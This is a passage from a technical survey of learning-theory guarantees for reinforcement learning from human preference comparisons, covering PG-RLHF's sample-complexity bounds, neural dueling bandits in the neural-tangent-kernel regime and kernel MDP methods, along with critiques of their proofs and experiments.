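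With one-hot features any function of state and action is linear, so in tabular problems the transfer error is zero. It is also zero in a linear MDP, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. If P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ν(s′) for some unknown vectors ν(s′), then

Q(s, a) − b(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·(μ* + γ Σ_s′ ν(s′)V(s′)).

This holds for any policy and bonus, since they enter only through V. The regression subtracts b because the bonus jumps between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which makes Q itself nonlinear.

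Q − b can be nonlinear in the features even when the reward is linear. Suppose the start state has three actions, with features (½, −½, 0), (½, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0). The middle action leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other two lead to a room with no reward. The rewarding room has features (0, 0, 1) and the empty one (0, 0, 0), so the reward is exactly linear with μ* = (0, 0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the middle action has value 9 and the others have value 0. But no linear function of these features can be higher at the middle action than at both of the others, and with equal data on all three, the best fit gives each a value of 3. The policy therefore keeps choosing uniformly and loses 6 of a possible 9. The value of ε_bias is 1.8. An extra feature marking the middle action would solve the problem, although the reward is already linear without it.

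The example requires at least two steps. In a contextual bandit Q is just the reward, so a linear reward is enough.

Transfer error can also be zero in problems that are far from linear. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, one action at the start earns ½ and the other leads into a binary tree of depth H with arbitrary features. Describing the tree as a linear MDP would take on the order of 2^H features. But the tree's features are orthogonal to those on the other branch, so errors inside the tree do not affect the value estimates outside it, and PC-PG provably finds a policy with a value of almost ½. The theorem for PG-RLHF is more restrictive because it requires the reward to be linear inside the tree as well. Some comparisons involve trajectories from the tree, and the same parameter vector must fit every comparison.

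### The bound, term by term

Let A be the number of actions, W_A = 4/(1 − γ)² and W_Q = 2/(1 − γ)². Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Du and colleagues bound the suboptimality by the sum of five terms.

| Term | Source of error |
|---|---|
| √(A ε_bias) / (1 − γ) | Features that cannot represent the values |
| W_A / ((1 − γ)√T) | Too few policy updates |
| W_Q √(βN) / ((1 − γ) M_SGD^(1/4)) | Noise in the value regression |
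| √(κβW_Q N d) / ((1 − γ) c_base^(1/4) M_HF^(1/4)) | Error in the fitted reward |
| d / ((1 − γ)Nβ) | Visits to poorly explored states and actions |

More data does not reduce the transfer-error term. The term contains √A because the definition of transfer error averages over actions, whereas a policy may always choose the action with the largest error. In the three-action example, the term is 46, including its constant of 2, although no policy can lose more than 9.

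The policy-update term comes from tracking the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one. Let Â be the fitted advantage, meaning an action's fitted value minus the policy's average. It is never larger than W_A. In a well-explored state, one update lowers the divergence by at least η times the average of Â under the optimal policy, minus η²W_A². The first policy is uniform, so the divergence starts at log A or less, and it is never negative. Over T updates, the average of Â under the optimal policy is therefore at most log A/(ηT) + ηW_A². The best choice of η makes this bound 2W_A√(log A/T).

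The regression term contains the fourth root of M_SGD because the excess squared error of stochastic gradient descent falls as 1/√M_SGD, and the term uses the square root of that error. The factor √(βN) converts an average error over the mixture into an error at individual well-explored pairs, those with φᵀΣₙ⁻¹φ below β.

The exploration term follows from optimism. Poorly explored states and actions appear to have the highest possible value, so a new policy visits them if it can. The data from those visits add new directions to Σₙ, which can happen only a limited number of times in a d-dimensional space. If the policy cannot reach them, the agent already has good data on everything it can reach.

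The reward term falls as the inverse fourth root of M_HF, so halving the term takes 16 times as many comparisons. The confidence ellipsoid from the offline analysis gives a parameter error of order 1/√M_HF, which produces an error of the same order in Q. Du and colleagues bound the resulting change in the squared regression loss, which is also of that order, then take a square root to bound the change in the fitted values.

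### The trajectory-level potential argument

The exploration and reward terms both rely on the elliptical potential lemma. Let x₁, …, x_N be vectors of length at most L, and let Aₙ = ζI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁ᵀ with ζ ≥ L². The quantity xₙᵀAₙ⁻¹xₙ measures how new xₙ is, given the earlier vectors. Adding xₙ multiplies the determinant of the matrix by exactly 1 + xₙᵀAₙ⁻¹xₙ. Since the determinant can never exceed (ζ + NL²/d)^d, the total novelty is limited:

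Σₙ xₙᵀAₙ⁻¹xₙ ≤ 2d log(1 + NL²/(ζd)).

With d = 110 and ζ = L², the average novelty is at most 0.51 over 1,000 vectors and 0.002 over a million.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent observes a reward for every state and action, so the vectors are the features of single steps. A person who compares trajectories does not reveal the reward of each step. Suppose steps with features e₁ and e₂ always occur together. The comparisons determine their total reward but not how it divides between them, and the novelty of e₁ alone stays high forever. This does not affect the choice of policy, because every policy collects both rewards or neither.

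Du and colleagues therefore keep each trajectory whole. Let φ(τ) be the summed features of a trajectory τ, and let Sₙ be the covariance of the compared differences in phase n, plus a small multiple of the identity. The error in Q due to the fitted reward is at most the average over trajectories of

|φ(τ)·(μ̂ − μ*)| ≤ ‖φ(τ)‖_Sₙ⁻¹ ‖μ̂ − μ*‖_Sₙ.

The ellipsoid bounds the right-hand factor. The left-hand factor measures how novel a whole trajectory is relative to whole-trajectory data, which is nearly what the lemma requires. Because each comparison uses a randomly chosen past phase, nSₙ behaves like the lemma's running sum over phases.

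The matrix contains differences φ(τ) − φ(τ′), where τ′ is a baseline trajectory, but the error involves φ(τ) alone. Since φ(τ) = (φ(τ) − φ(τ′)) + φ(τ′), the lemma bounds the contribution of the difference, and the baseline condition bounds that of φ(τ′). The squared novelty, measured with nSₙ and summed over all N phases, is then at most 4d log(1 + N/d) + (4d/c_base) log N. This bound grows only logarithmically in N, so the average per phase goes to zero.

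### Where ε^(−18) comes from

The full bound in the appendix has a term that the main theorem omits. Even with unlimited comparisons, the multiple of the identity in Sₙ leaves a reward error of order √β N^(1/4). With d, γ and κ fixed, the settings needed for a suboptimality of ε can then be derived one after another.

1. The exploration term is at most ε if Nβ is of order 1/ε.
2. The leftover term √β N^(1/4) equals (β · Nβ)^(1/4), or (β/ε)^(1/4). To bring it down to ε, β must be of order ε⁵, so N is of order ε^(−6).
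3. The regression and reward terms are of order √(Nβ)/M^(1/4), so M_SGD and M_HF must both be of order ε^(−6).
4. The policy-update term requires T to be of order ε^(−2).
5. The estimate of Σₙ, a sum of up to N noisy matrices, requires K to be of order N², or ε^(−12).

The number of samples is proportional to N(K + M_HF + T·M_SGD). The largest term, NK, is of order ε^(−18), while the number of comparisons, N·M_HF, is of order ε^(−12). Halving ε multiplies the samples by 262,144 and the comparisons by 4,096. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, attribute ε^(−18) to Du and colleagues and call it impractical. That figure is correct for PG-RLHF, but they also describe Du and colleagues' paper as restricted to linear rewards, which overlooks NN-PG-RLHF, its version with a neural reward.

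PC-PG needs only ε^(−11) samples. PG-RLHF needs much larger values of N, K, T and M_SGD than PC-PG to reach the same guaranteed accuracy. Du and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons adds little to the sample complexity, but they compare the two algorithms at equal values of these parameters.

Most of this gap comes from the step that produces the fourth root. The value regression projects Q − b onto a convex set of linear functions, and projecting two functions onto a convex set never moves them further apart. The fitted values therefore change by no more than Q does, in root-mean-square terms. Using this fact instead of the bound on the squared loss makes the reward term fall as 1/√M_HF, so halving it takes 4 times as many comparisons. The leftover term becomes √β, so β can be of order ε², as in PC-PG.

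| Quantity | PC-PG | PG-RLHF, published proof | PG-RLHF, projection argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | ε² | ε⁵ | ε² |
| Phases N | ε^(−3) | ε^(−6) | ε^(−3) |
| Covariance samples K | ε^(−6) | ε^(−12) | ε^(−6) |
| Policy updates T | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) |
| Regression samples M_SGD | ε^(−6) | ε^(−6) | ε^(−6) |
| Comparisons per phase M_HF | none | ε^(−6) | ε^(−3) |
| Total samples | ε^(−11) | ε^(−18) | ε^(−11) |
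| Total comparisons | none | ε^(−12) | ε^(−6) |

So Du and colleagues' conclusion holds up better than their own bound suggests, provided κ is a constant.

However, trajectories in this setting have random lengths, and the proof uses a length W_τ that no trajectory in the whole run is likely to exceed. W_τ grows with the logarithm of the number of trajectories, so κ, which is about e^(2W_τ), grows as a power of that number. For γ = 0.9, κ grows at least as fast as the 20th power of M_HF. The theorem requires M_HF to exceed a multiple of κ², so as written no number of comparisons is enough. Stopping every trajectory after 44 steps would fix this and change no policy's value by more than 0.1, but κ in the bound would then be about 10^38.

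### The Bidirectional Lock experiment

Du and colleagues tested PG-RLHF on a smaller and noisier version of the combination lock. It has two locks of five levels, with a good and a bad state at each level. From the start state, one of the five actions leads to the first good state of lock 1, and the others lead at random to that lock's first bad state or to either first state of lock 2. At each level, the good action moves the agent to the next good state with probability 0.95. Any mistake sends it into the bad states for the rest of the lock. The last good state gives a reward of 1 in lock 1 and 0.3 in lock 2, and each bad state gives 0.02. A uniformly random policy reaches the last good state of lock 1 about once in 3,800 runs, even if no run stops early.

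The environment has 22 states and 5 actions, so one-hot features give d = 110. Du and colleagues set γ = 0.9, N = 30 and K = M_SGD = M_HF = 2,500, and ran each algorithm 50 times with T = 50, 100 and 200. PG-RLHF learned the optimal policy without observing rewards and performed about as well as PC-PG.

This is evidence that the algorithm can work, but it hardly tests the theorem. Without its constants, the exploration term is at least 36 for any β that allows a bonus, while no policy in this environment has a value above 1. For ε = 0.1, the theorem's setting of T is about 93 billion. Total rewards also stay between 0 and 1, so the true reward gaps correspond to a κ of only about 5. One-hot features guarantee zero transfer error, but they give each state-action pair its own reward parameter, so there is nothing to generalise.

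### Does the ratio explain the efficiency of human feedback?

The paper's formula gives (K + 2M_HF + 2T·M_SGD)N trajectories and N·M_HF comparisons. The experiment always uses 30 × 2,500 = 75,000 comparisons.

| T | Trajectories | Comparisons | Comparisons per 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,725,000 | 75,000 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 15,225,000 | 75,000 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 30,225,000 | 75,000 | 0.25 |

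The conference slides by Du and colleagues give almost the same ratios: 0.962%, 0.490% and 0.248%. The paper argues that M_HF and M_SGD are about equal because their error terms shrink at the same rate, so the ratio is about 1/T. It uses this ratio to explain the small share of human feedback in early experiments.

The ratio mostly follows from the order of the loops. When K, M_SGD and M_HF are equal, it is exactly 1/(2T + 3), regardless of what the agent learns. Doubling T roughly halves the ratio even if the extra updates don't improve the policy, so an optimiser that wastes updates can appear to use human feedback more efficiently than a good one. The 75,000 comparisons amount to about 680 for each of the 110 reward parameters, although each fit uses only the latest 2,500. A better test would lower M_HF until PG-RLHF performed worse than PC-PG.

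In the theorem, the tuned M_HF is also larger than M_SGD, by a factor of κ²d²/(W_Q²c_base) ignoring constants. For d = 110, γ = 0.9 and κ = 22,028, which corresponds to reward gaps of up to 10, this factor is at least 150 million. The ratio is then small only if T is larger than this factor.

The reward error in the bound does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. One fitted reward can be used for all T policies in a phase because the ellipsoid limits its error in every direction, and later comparisons use the policies that the phase produced. People therefore don't have to judge every intermediate policy. This saves feedback compared with any method that requests it after each update, but it does not show that the total number of comparisons is small.

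### A value-based alternative

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, approach the same problem without policy gradients. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, aims for low regret in linear MDPs with episodes of H steps. In each round, it fits the reward by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise to the fitted parameter, with more noise in directions that the compared trajectories covered poorly. It then works backwards from the last step, estimating values by least squares and adding noise to those estimates too, and follows the greedy policy for the noisy values.

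The noise replaces the exploration bonus. A bonus for uncertainty about a reward learned from comparisons would depend on whole trajectories and would not split into per-step rewards, so dynamic programming could not maximise it. A randomly perturbed parameter still defines an ordinary reward for each step. PG-RLHF also avoids this problem, by basing its bonus on how often past policies visited individual states and actions.

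PR-LSVI needs no baseline policy because it compares a trajectory from the newest greedy policy with one from the policy before it. Wu and Sun point out that two trajectories from the same policy become nearly identical as that policy becomes deterministic, so comparing them gives little information. PG-RLHF rules out a similar loss of information by assuming a condition on its baseline policy.

The algorithm also requests a comparison only when two reward parameters drawn from the noisy distribution differ enough, on average, in the reward gap they assign to the two trajectories. PG-RLHF requests M_HF comparisons in every phase, however accurate its reward estimate already is. Wu and Sun prove a near-optimal trade-off between regret and the number of queries, which addresses the amount of human feedback needed more directly than the 1/T ratio does.

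PR-LSVI requires a stronger assumption about the environment than PG-RLHF does, because both the transitions and the reward must be linear in the features. This assumption fails in the three-action example, so the guarantee for PR-LSVI does not apply there, whereas the one for PG-RLHF still holds with a large transfer-error term. The bounds for PR-LSVI are also polynomial in the curvature factor κ.

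## How can a wide neural network be analysed as if it were linear?

The linear proofs represent each comparison as the difference between two fixed feature vectors. Training a neural network changes its hidden layers and therefore its features. But if the network is wide enough, no single weight has to move far, and the network behaves like a linear model with a huge number of fixed features. This is the kernel regime, and NN-PG-RLHF, Du and colleagues' algorithm for neural rewards and policies, also relies on it. Almost every step of the linear proofs then still works. However, the main theorem for comparisons requires networks too wide to build, and for many inputs its regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

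### The gradient as a feature map

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be its random initial weights. Close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. A suitable initialisation makes f(x; θ₀) zero, for example by pairing units whose outputs cancel. What remains is linear in θ − θ₀, with g(x) as the feature vector. Since g is a nonlinear function of x, this model can represent nonlinear rewards.

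In the two-layer ReLU network introduced earlier, the gradient with respect to the inner weights of unit ℓ is b_ℓx/√m if the unit is on at the start and zero if it is off. So g(x) consists of m blocks, about half of them scaled copies of x and the rest zeros. The linear approximation is exact until some unit switches on or off.

In a wider network, a smaller fraction of the units switch on or off during training. Suppose x has length 1, the outer weights are ±1, the initial inner weights are standard normal, and training must raise the output at x by 1. About m/2 of the m units are on. If each of these moves a distance δ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by √m δ/2, so δ = 2/√m. With 10,000 units, each active unit moves by 0.02, about 0.4% of the units switch off, and the linear approximation is wrong by about 0.004. With 100 units, about 4% switch off and the error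 is about 0.04.

The inner product g(x)·g(x′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It determines how much a training step on x changes the prediction at x′. For unit vectors at an angle α, in radians, the kernel of the two-layer network approaches

k(x, x′) = cos α × (π − α)/(2π)

as m grows, because a random unit is on for both inputs with probability (π − α)/(2π). The table compares it with a linear model on the same inputs, after a training step that raises the prediction at x by 1.

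| Angle between x and x′ | Change at x′, linear model | Change at x′, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

A linear model cannot raise the reward at x without lowering it equally at −x, but a wide network can.

### Effective dimension

The vector g(x) has one coordinate per weight. A small network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,800 weights, so a bound proportional to the number of coordinates would be of little use, and would get worse as the network got wider.

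The elliptical potential lemma suggests a better measure. In the linear setting, the lemma bounds a log-determinant by d times a logarithm. Analyses of wide networks keep the log-determinant itself and call it the effective dimension:

d̃ = log det(I + M/(κλ)) = Σⱼ log(1 + eⱼ/(κλ)).

Here λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, and M, with eigenvalues eⱼ, is the sum of (g(x) − g(x′))(g(x) − g(x′))ᵀ/m over all rounds and all pairs of available options. A direction in which the options hardly vary adds almost nothing to d̃. If M/(κλ) has three eigenvalues of 1,000 and a million eigenvalues of one millionth, d̃ is about 22, even though the model has more than a million parameters.

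The effective dimension d̃ depends on which options appear and grows with the number of rounds T, whereas the number of features d is fixed in advance. For a linear model, d̃ grows like d log T, so the two differ only by a logarithmic factor, but for a wide network d̃ can grow as a power of T.

Definitions of d̃ vary slightly, but Bae and Lee (2025) point out in *Neural Logistic Bandits* that the common ones agree up to logarithmic factors. The version for comparisons tends to be larger than the one for numerical rewards because it sums over pairs of options.

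### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply these ideas to a contextual bandit with comparisons. In each round the learner sees K options, chooses two and observes which one a person prefers. The true reward r is unknown and may be nonlinear, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner trains a ReLU network on all past comparisons by minimising

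L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log σ(f(winner; θ) − f(loser; θ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The second term keeps the weights near their starting values.

The first option, x₁, is the one with the highest predicted reward. The second, x₂, maximises

f(x; θ) + R u(x, x₁),

where u(x, x₁) is the length of (g(x) − g(x₁))/√m in the norm ‖·‖_V⁻¹. The matrix V is κλI plus the sum of (g(x) − g(x′))(g(x) − g(x′))ᵀ/m over the pairs compared so far. This is the same measure of novelty as in the linear analysis, with gradients in place of features. Suppose three options have predicted rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the bonuses R u relative to the first are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The learner then compares the first option with the third, whose optimistic value is 1.2. Verma and colleagues also analyse a version based on Thompson sampling, which picks the second option by adding random noise to the predicted differences instead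 of a bonus. It has the same regret bound up to constants and logarithms.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The reward lies between −1 and 1, so κ is at most 9.5.
- The NTK matrix over all TK options that appear during the run is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue λ₀.
- The quantity √(2rᵀH⁻¹r) is at most B, where H is the NTK matrix and r lists the true rewards of those options.
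- The width exceeds a polynomial in T, K, κ, 1/λ₀ and other quantities.

The second assumption replaces realizability. If H is positive definite and the network is wide enough, the linearised network can reproduce any list of TK rewards exactly. According to Bae and Lee, H is positive definite if no two feature vectors are parallel. Taken literally, this condition excludes a fixed catalogue of options, because a vector that appears twice gives H two identical rows, but counting each distinct vector once avoids the problem.

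The effective restriction on the reward is the size of B. If r fits the kernel well, B stays bounded as T grows. For an arbitrary list of rewards, the assumptions guarantee only that B is at most √(2TK/λ₀). With B that large, the regret bound grows at least linearly in T.

### From the network to a regret bound

The proof first bounds the error in predicted reward differences.

1. For some weights θ*, the linearised network equals r on every available option, and θ* lies within B/√m of θ₀.
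2. Training also keeps the weights close to θ₀. At the start every predicted reward is zero, so each comparison contributes log 2 to the sum and the loss after t comparisons is below t/m. Training cannot end with a higher loss. The penalty alone is therefore at most t/m, which puts the trained weights within √(2t/(λm)) of θ₀. (This distance shrinks with m, unlike the total movement in the two-layer example, because the network here has no factor 1/√m in front and starts with smaller weights.)
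3. Within that distance, the network differs from its linearisation by at most an error ε, which shrinks as m grows.
4. What remains is logistic regression on the differences g(x) − g(x′). The offline argument applies, with √d̃ in place of √d.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted difference between any two available options is therefore at most R u(x, x′) + 2ε, where

R = κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(κλ) + 1.

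The first term of R comes from noise in the answers and the second from the penalty. The 1 accounts for the effect of linearisation on the fit. The proof also assumes that training ends where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, so it ignores optimisation error.

The rule for choosing options turns this into a regret bound. Ignoring ε, let x* be the best option and let u be the value of u(x₂, x₁). The reward of x₁ is below that of x* by at most f(x*) − f(x₁) + R u(x*, x₁). This is at most f(x₂) − f(x₁) + R u because x₂ has the highest optimistic value, and that is at most R u because x₁ has the highest prediction. The reward of x₂ is below that of x₁ by at most f(x₁) − f(x₂) + R u. Adding this to the bound f(x₂) − f(x₁) + R u cancels the f terms, so the reward of x₂ is below that of x* by at most 2R u. The average regret of the round is therefore at most 1.5R u, which can be large only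 if the comparison is informative.

By the elliptical potential lemma, the squares of u add up to at most a constant times d̃ over the whole run. The total regret is then of order

(κ√d̃ + B√(κλ)) √(T d̃),

or κd̃√T when B is small. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list κd√T as the bound for several linear dueling bandit algorithms, so the only change is from d to d̃. The same substitution works in variants of the problem. In *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025), groups of users share preferences, and in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026), answers arrive late. Both papers prove a neural bound that mirrors the linear one.

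Bae and Lee reduce the factor κ to √κ, proving a bound of order d̃√(κT), by weighting each observation by its own variance instead of assuming the worst case for all of them. They study yes-or-no feedback on single options, but the result extends to comparisons. The improvement divides the bound by about 3 for rewards between −1 and 1, and by about 150 for rewards between −5 and 5.

### How fast does the effective dimension grow?

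Total regret cannot exceed 2T when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a bound of κd̃√T is informative only if d̃ is below 2√T/κ. Ignoring constants, this threshold is 21 for 10,000 rounds. The bound guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues assume that it does, and compare this assumption to an eigenvalue condition in earlier work on linear dueling bandits.

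Whether the assumption holds depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the j-th eigenvalue is of order j^(−β) and the inputs are evenly spread, the j-th eigenvalue of M is of order T j^(−β). About T^(1/β) of the eigenvalues of M exceed 1, and each of these adds a logarithmic term to d̃. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves an upper bound of the same order for comparisons. The assumption is therefore safe only for β > 2.

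For Matérn kernels, a standard family with a smoothness parameter ν, β equals 1 + 2ν/D for inputs in D dimensions. The two-layer kernel above has a kink at α = 0, like the Matérn kernel with ν = ½. Unit vectors with d coordinates form a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so β = 1 + 1/(d − 1), which is at most 2 for d ≥ 2. With five features, β is 1.25 and d̃ grows like T^0.8. The regret bound then grows like T^1.3, which is worse than the trivial bound of 2T.

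The assumption can still hold for less varied inputs. If only N different options appear, d̃ grows no faster than N log T. But a learner that estimates a separate reward for each option also has about N parameters, so a bound of that size shows no benefit from generalisation.

The requirement on d̃ is weaker if the learner chooses the context as well as the two options. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the worst suboptimality over all contexts then falls as √(d̃/T), so d̃ only has to grow more slowly than T. If d̃ grows like T^0.8, halving the suboptimality still takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons. The argument also requires the gradient differences to vary in every direction of weight space, which is impossible for a network with more weights than there are distinct pairs of options.

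### How wide is wide enough?

The regret bound treats the linearisation error ε as negligible, which requires it to be of order 1/T. Verma and colleagues state that after t comparisons

ε = C m^(−1/6) √(log m) L³ (t/λ)^(4/3),

where L is the number of layers of weights and C is an unspecified constant. Ignoring logarithms, constants and depth, and setting t = T, ε falls to 1/T when m^(1/6) = T^(7/3), so m = T^14. For 1,000 rounds the width is 10^42. The weights between two such layers would number 10^84, more than the atoms in the observable universe.

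Part of this comes from an algebra error. The preceding expression in the proof contains the distance from step 2, raised to the power 4/3. That distance is proportional to √t, so the power of t should be 2/3. With this correction, the error condition requires a width of T^10, or 10^30 for 1,000 rounds.

Most of the rest comes from the exponent −1/6. Even if training moved the weights only the distance B/√m that the true reward requires, ε would be of order m^(−1/6), and the width would have to be T^6, or 10^18. The theorem's bound has to hold for even the worst set of weights within that distance, whereas in the two-layer example the weights moved in one favourable direction and the error fell as m^(−1/2).

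Verma and colleagues also present their confidence bound as a guarantee for RLHF reward models, but at practical widths it is too loose to guarantee anything. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, 1,000 comparisons and λ = 1, the corrected formula gives an error of about 2,800C, while the true rewards lie between −1 and 1. A real network may well be close to linear in its weights, but this theorem cannot be used to prove it.

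### The experiments

Verma and colleagues tested their two neural algorithms on two synthetic rewards, 10(x·v)² ("Square") and cos(3x·v) ("Cosine"), where v is a random vector unknown to the learner. Each round offered five options, each with five features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had two hidden layers of width 50. Over 20 repetitions of each experiment, both neural algorithms had lower regret than three linear baselines, whose regret grew linearly with the number of rounds. Regret rose when the number of options or features increased from 5 to 25. The experiments used the exploration weight that worked best for the linear baselines, so the comparison was not tuned in the networks' favour.

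But the linear baselines could not fit either reward. Both rewards take the same value at x and −x, and the features are symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit to randomly drawn options is a constant. A fairer baseline would be a linear model with the 15 products of pairs of features (squares included), which represents the Square reward exactly. The experiments show that a network can learn these nonlinear rewards from comparisons, but they do not test the network against other nonlinear methods.

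The implementation also differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the bonus | Gradient at the initial weights | Gradient at the current weights, recomputed each round |
| Penalty | Distance from the initial weights | Distance from zero |
| Exploration weight | Calculated from κ, d̃ and B | 1 |
| Training | Exact stationary point before each round | 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds |
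| Largest reward | 1 | 250 for Square |

With κ = 9.5, d̃ = 10 and B = 1, the theorem's exploration weight would be about 14. The Square reward averages about 5.6, so the outcome of many comparisons is almost certain. The first row matters most, because features that change during training take the algorithm outside the kernel regime. The good results are therefore evidence that a practical method inspired by the theorem works, but only weak evidence for the theorem's explanation of why it works.

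### Kernels in sequential problems

In a bandit, the learner has to estimate only a reward, but with several steps it must also estimate how its actions affect later states. Pavlovic and colleagues extend preference learning to the multi-step case with PROSTO, an algorithm for kernel MDPs. A kernel MDP is a linear MDP that uses a kernel's feature map, which may have infinitely many dimensions.

In each episode, two policies start from the same state and run for H steps, and a person compares the two trajectories once. PROSTO fits the reward by penalised logistic regression on the difference between the trajectories' summed features. A separate regression estimates the value of the next state. To explore, PROSTO adds random noise to the fitted reward, as Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI does in linear MDPs, and also adds a bonus for uncertainty about transitions. Two independent draws of the noise produce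 the two policies.

The main difficulty is that the estimated value of the next state is random and depends on past data, so a confidence bound must hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. In a linear MDP, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate this class of value functions grows logarithmically with the required accuracy. For a kernel, it grows as a power of the accuracy, with an exponent that increases without limit as β approaches 1. Pavlovic and colleagues control this growth with penalties that increase with the number of episodes N. Stronger penalties make the class simpler but bias the estimates.

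The resulting regret is of order κN^(1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1))) times a power of H. The table compares this with the bound for neural dueling bandits, assuming that d̃ grows like T^(1/β).

| β | Neural dueling bandits | PROSTO | Factor in episodes to halve PROSTO's average regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | T^1.30 | N^0.989 | 10^27 |
| 2 | T^1.00 | N^0.917 | 4,096 |
| 4 | T^0.75 | N^0.775 | 22 |
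| 10 | T^0.60 | N^0.632 | 7 |

PROSTO's average regret goes to zero for every β above 1, including values at which the bandit bound is useless, but for rough kernels the rate is too slow to matter. No one knows whether a better rate is possible. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that the only known way to get optimal rates is to divide the space of states and actions into small regions, which doesn't work when a single comparison covers a whole trajectory. The bound also contains κ, which grows exponentially with H.

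The running time is polynomial in N, but drawing the noise alone takes on the order of N^(6D) operations for a kernel with ν ≥ 1, where D is the number of state and action coordinates. With three coordinates and 100 episodes, that is 10^36 operations. In simulations with two state coordinates and one action coordinate, average regret fell towards zero and total regret stayed below the predicted curve. Neither the algorithm nor the simulations use a neural network. The analysis is relevant to neural networks because a very wide network behaves like a kernel method, but a theorem for actual networks would have to include the linearisation error at every step.

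### Features that never change

The main objection to the kernel regime is that the network learns no features. Its feature map g depends on the random initial weights, not on people's preferences, and training changes only the coefficients on those features. In practice, reward training can change a language model's internal representation, which cannot happen in the kernel regime.

The linear analysis leaves out a network's ability to turn its hidden units towards the directions that matter. The Square reward, for example, depends on x only through the single direction v. With 100 features, v has 100 unknown coordinates, and a network that could turn its hidden units towards v would have little else to learn. The limiting kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike. A method built on this kernel must therefore learn the Square reward as a general quadratic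 function, which has 5,050 coefficients for 100 features.

Defenders answer that the approximation is useful, though incomplete. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, call the NTK a useful proxy for finite networks in supervised learning. It gives an explicit formula for how predictions change during training, whereas observing the updates of an actual network often explains little. They accept that the usual assumptions do not fit reinforcement learning, where the data and targets keep changing, and derive a version that allows for both. They tested it in a deterministic grid world, where learning was stable and an exploration method based on the formula needed fewer samples. This addresses the complaint about changing data but not the one about features, because their analysis proves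 that the kernel stays constant throughout training.

Another response is to let the algorithm change the features. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) writes the reward as a vector of last-layer weights times a representation that a deep network computes. To explore, the algorithm only needs to track uncertainty about the last layer, which takes far less computation than using the gradient of every weight. The regret analysis still relies on an NTK matrix.

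## What is guaranteed when reward, value function and policy are all neural networks?

NN-PG-RLHF replaces the linear models in PG-RLHF with neural networks. Its guarantee has the same structure as the linear one, plus an approximation error that is meant to shrink as the networks get wider. But the stated bound gets worse with width, because its curvature factor κ grows exponentially with √m, where m is the width. This growth comes from a loose step in the proof, so it is not evidence that wide networks fail. Gaur and colleagues instead assume that optimisation never gets stuck. Their theorem bounds how well the reward fits people's choices, but a good fit in their sense does not ensure a good policy.

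### Three networks near their starting weights

Du and colleagues use a separate two-layer ReLU network of width m for each of the reward, the value function and the policy. The outer weights are random numbers between −1 and 1 and stay fixed during training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the inner weights, and if a step takes them more than a distance R from their initial values, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point within that distance.

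The phases are those of PG-RLHF. Maximum likelihood on the phase's comparisons trains the reward network, and least squares trains the value network.

To measure how novel a state and action are, the algorithm's bonus uses the gradient of the value network's output at the starting weights, written ψ(s, a), in place of φ(s, a). The elliptical potential lemma requires these gradients to stay fixed for the whole run, because it adds up information from all phases in one matrix with md rows and columns. With the 110 features of the Bidirectional Lock and a width of 65,536, storing this matrix directly would take 52 trillion entries.

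The policy network has an inverse temperature α and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(αf(s, a; w)). Scaling all the inner weights of a ReLU network by α scales its output by α, so the policy depends only on the product αw. Each update adds η times the value network's weights to this product. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the update changes the action probabilities exactly as in the log-linear case.

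### The added assumptions

The first assumption is that the reward equals the starting network plus an average over infinitely many random hidden units, where a unit with weights u contributes φ·ν(u) when it is on. No coordinate of ν may exceed R/√d. Linear rewards satisfy this assumption if R is large enough. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, half the units are on for any input, so setting ν(u) = 2μ* for every unit makes the average φ·μ*. For the Bidirectional Lock, where the largest reward is 1 and the features are one-hot, R has to be at least 2√110, or about 21.

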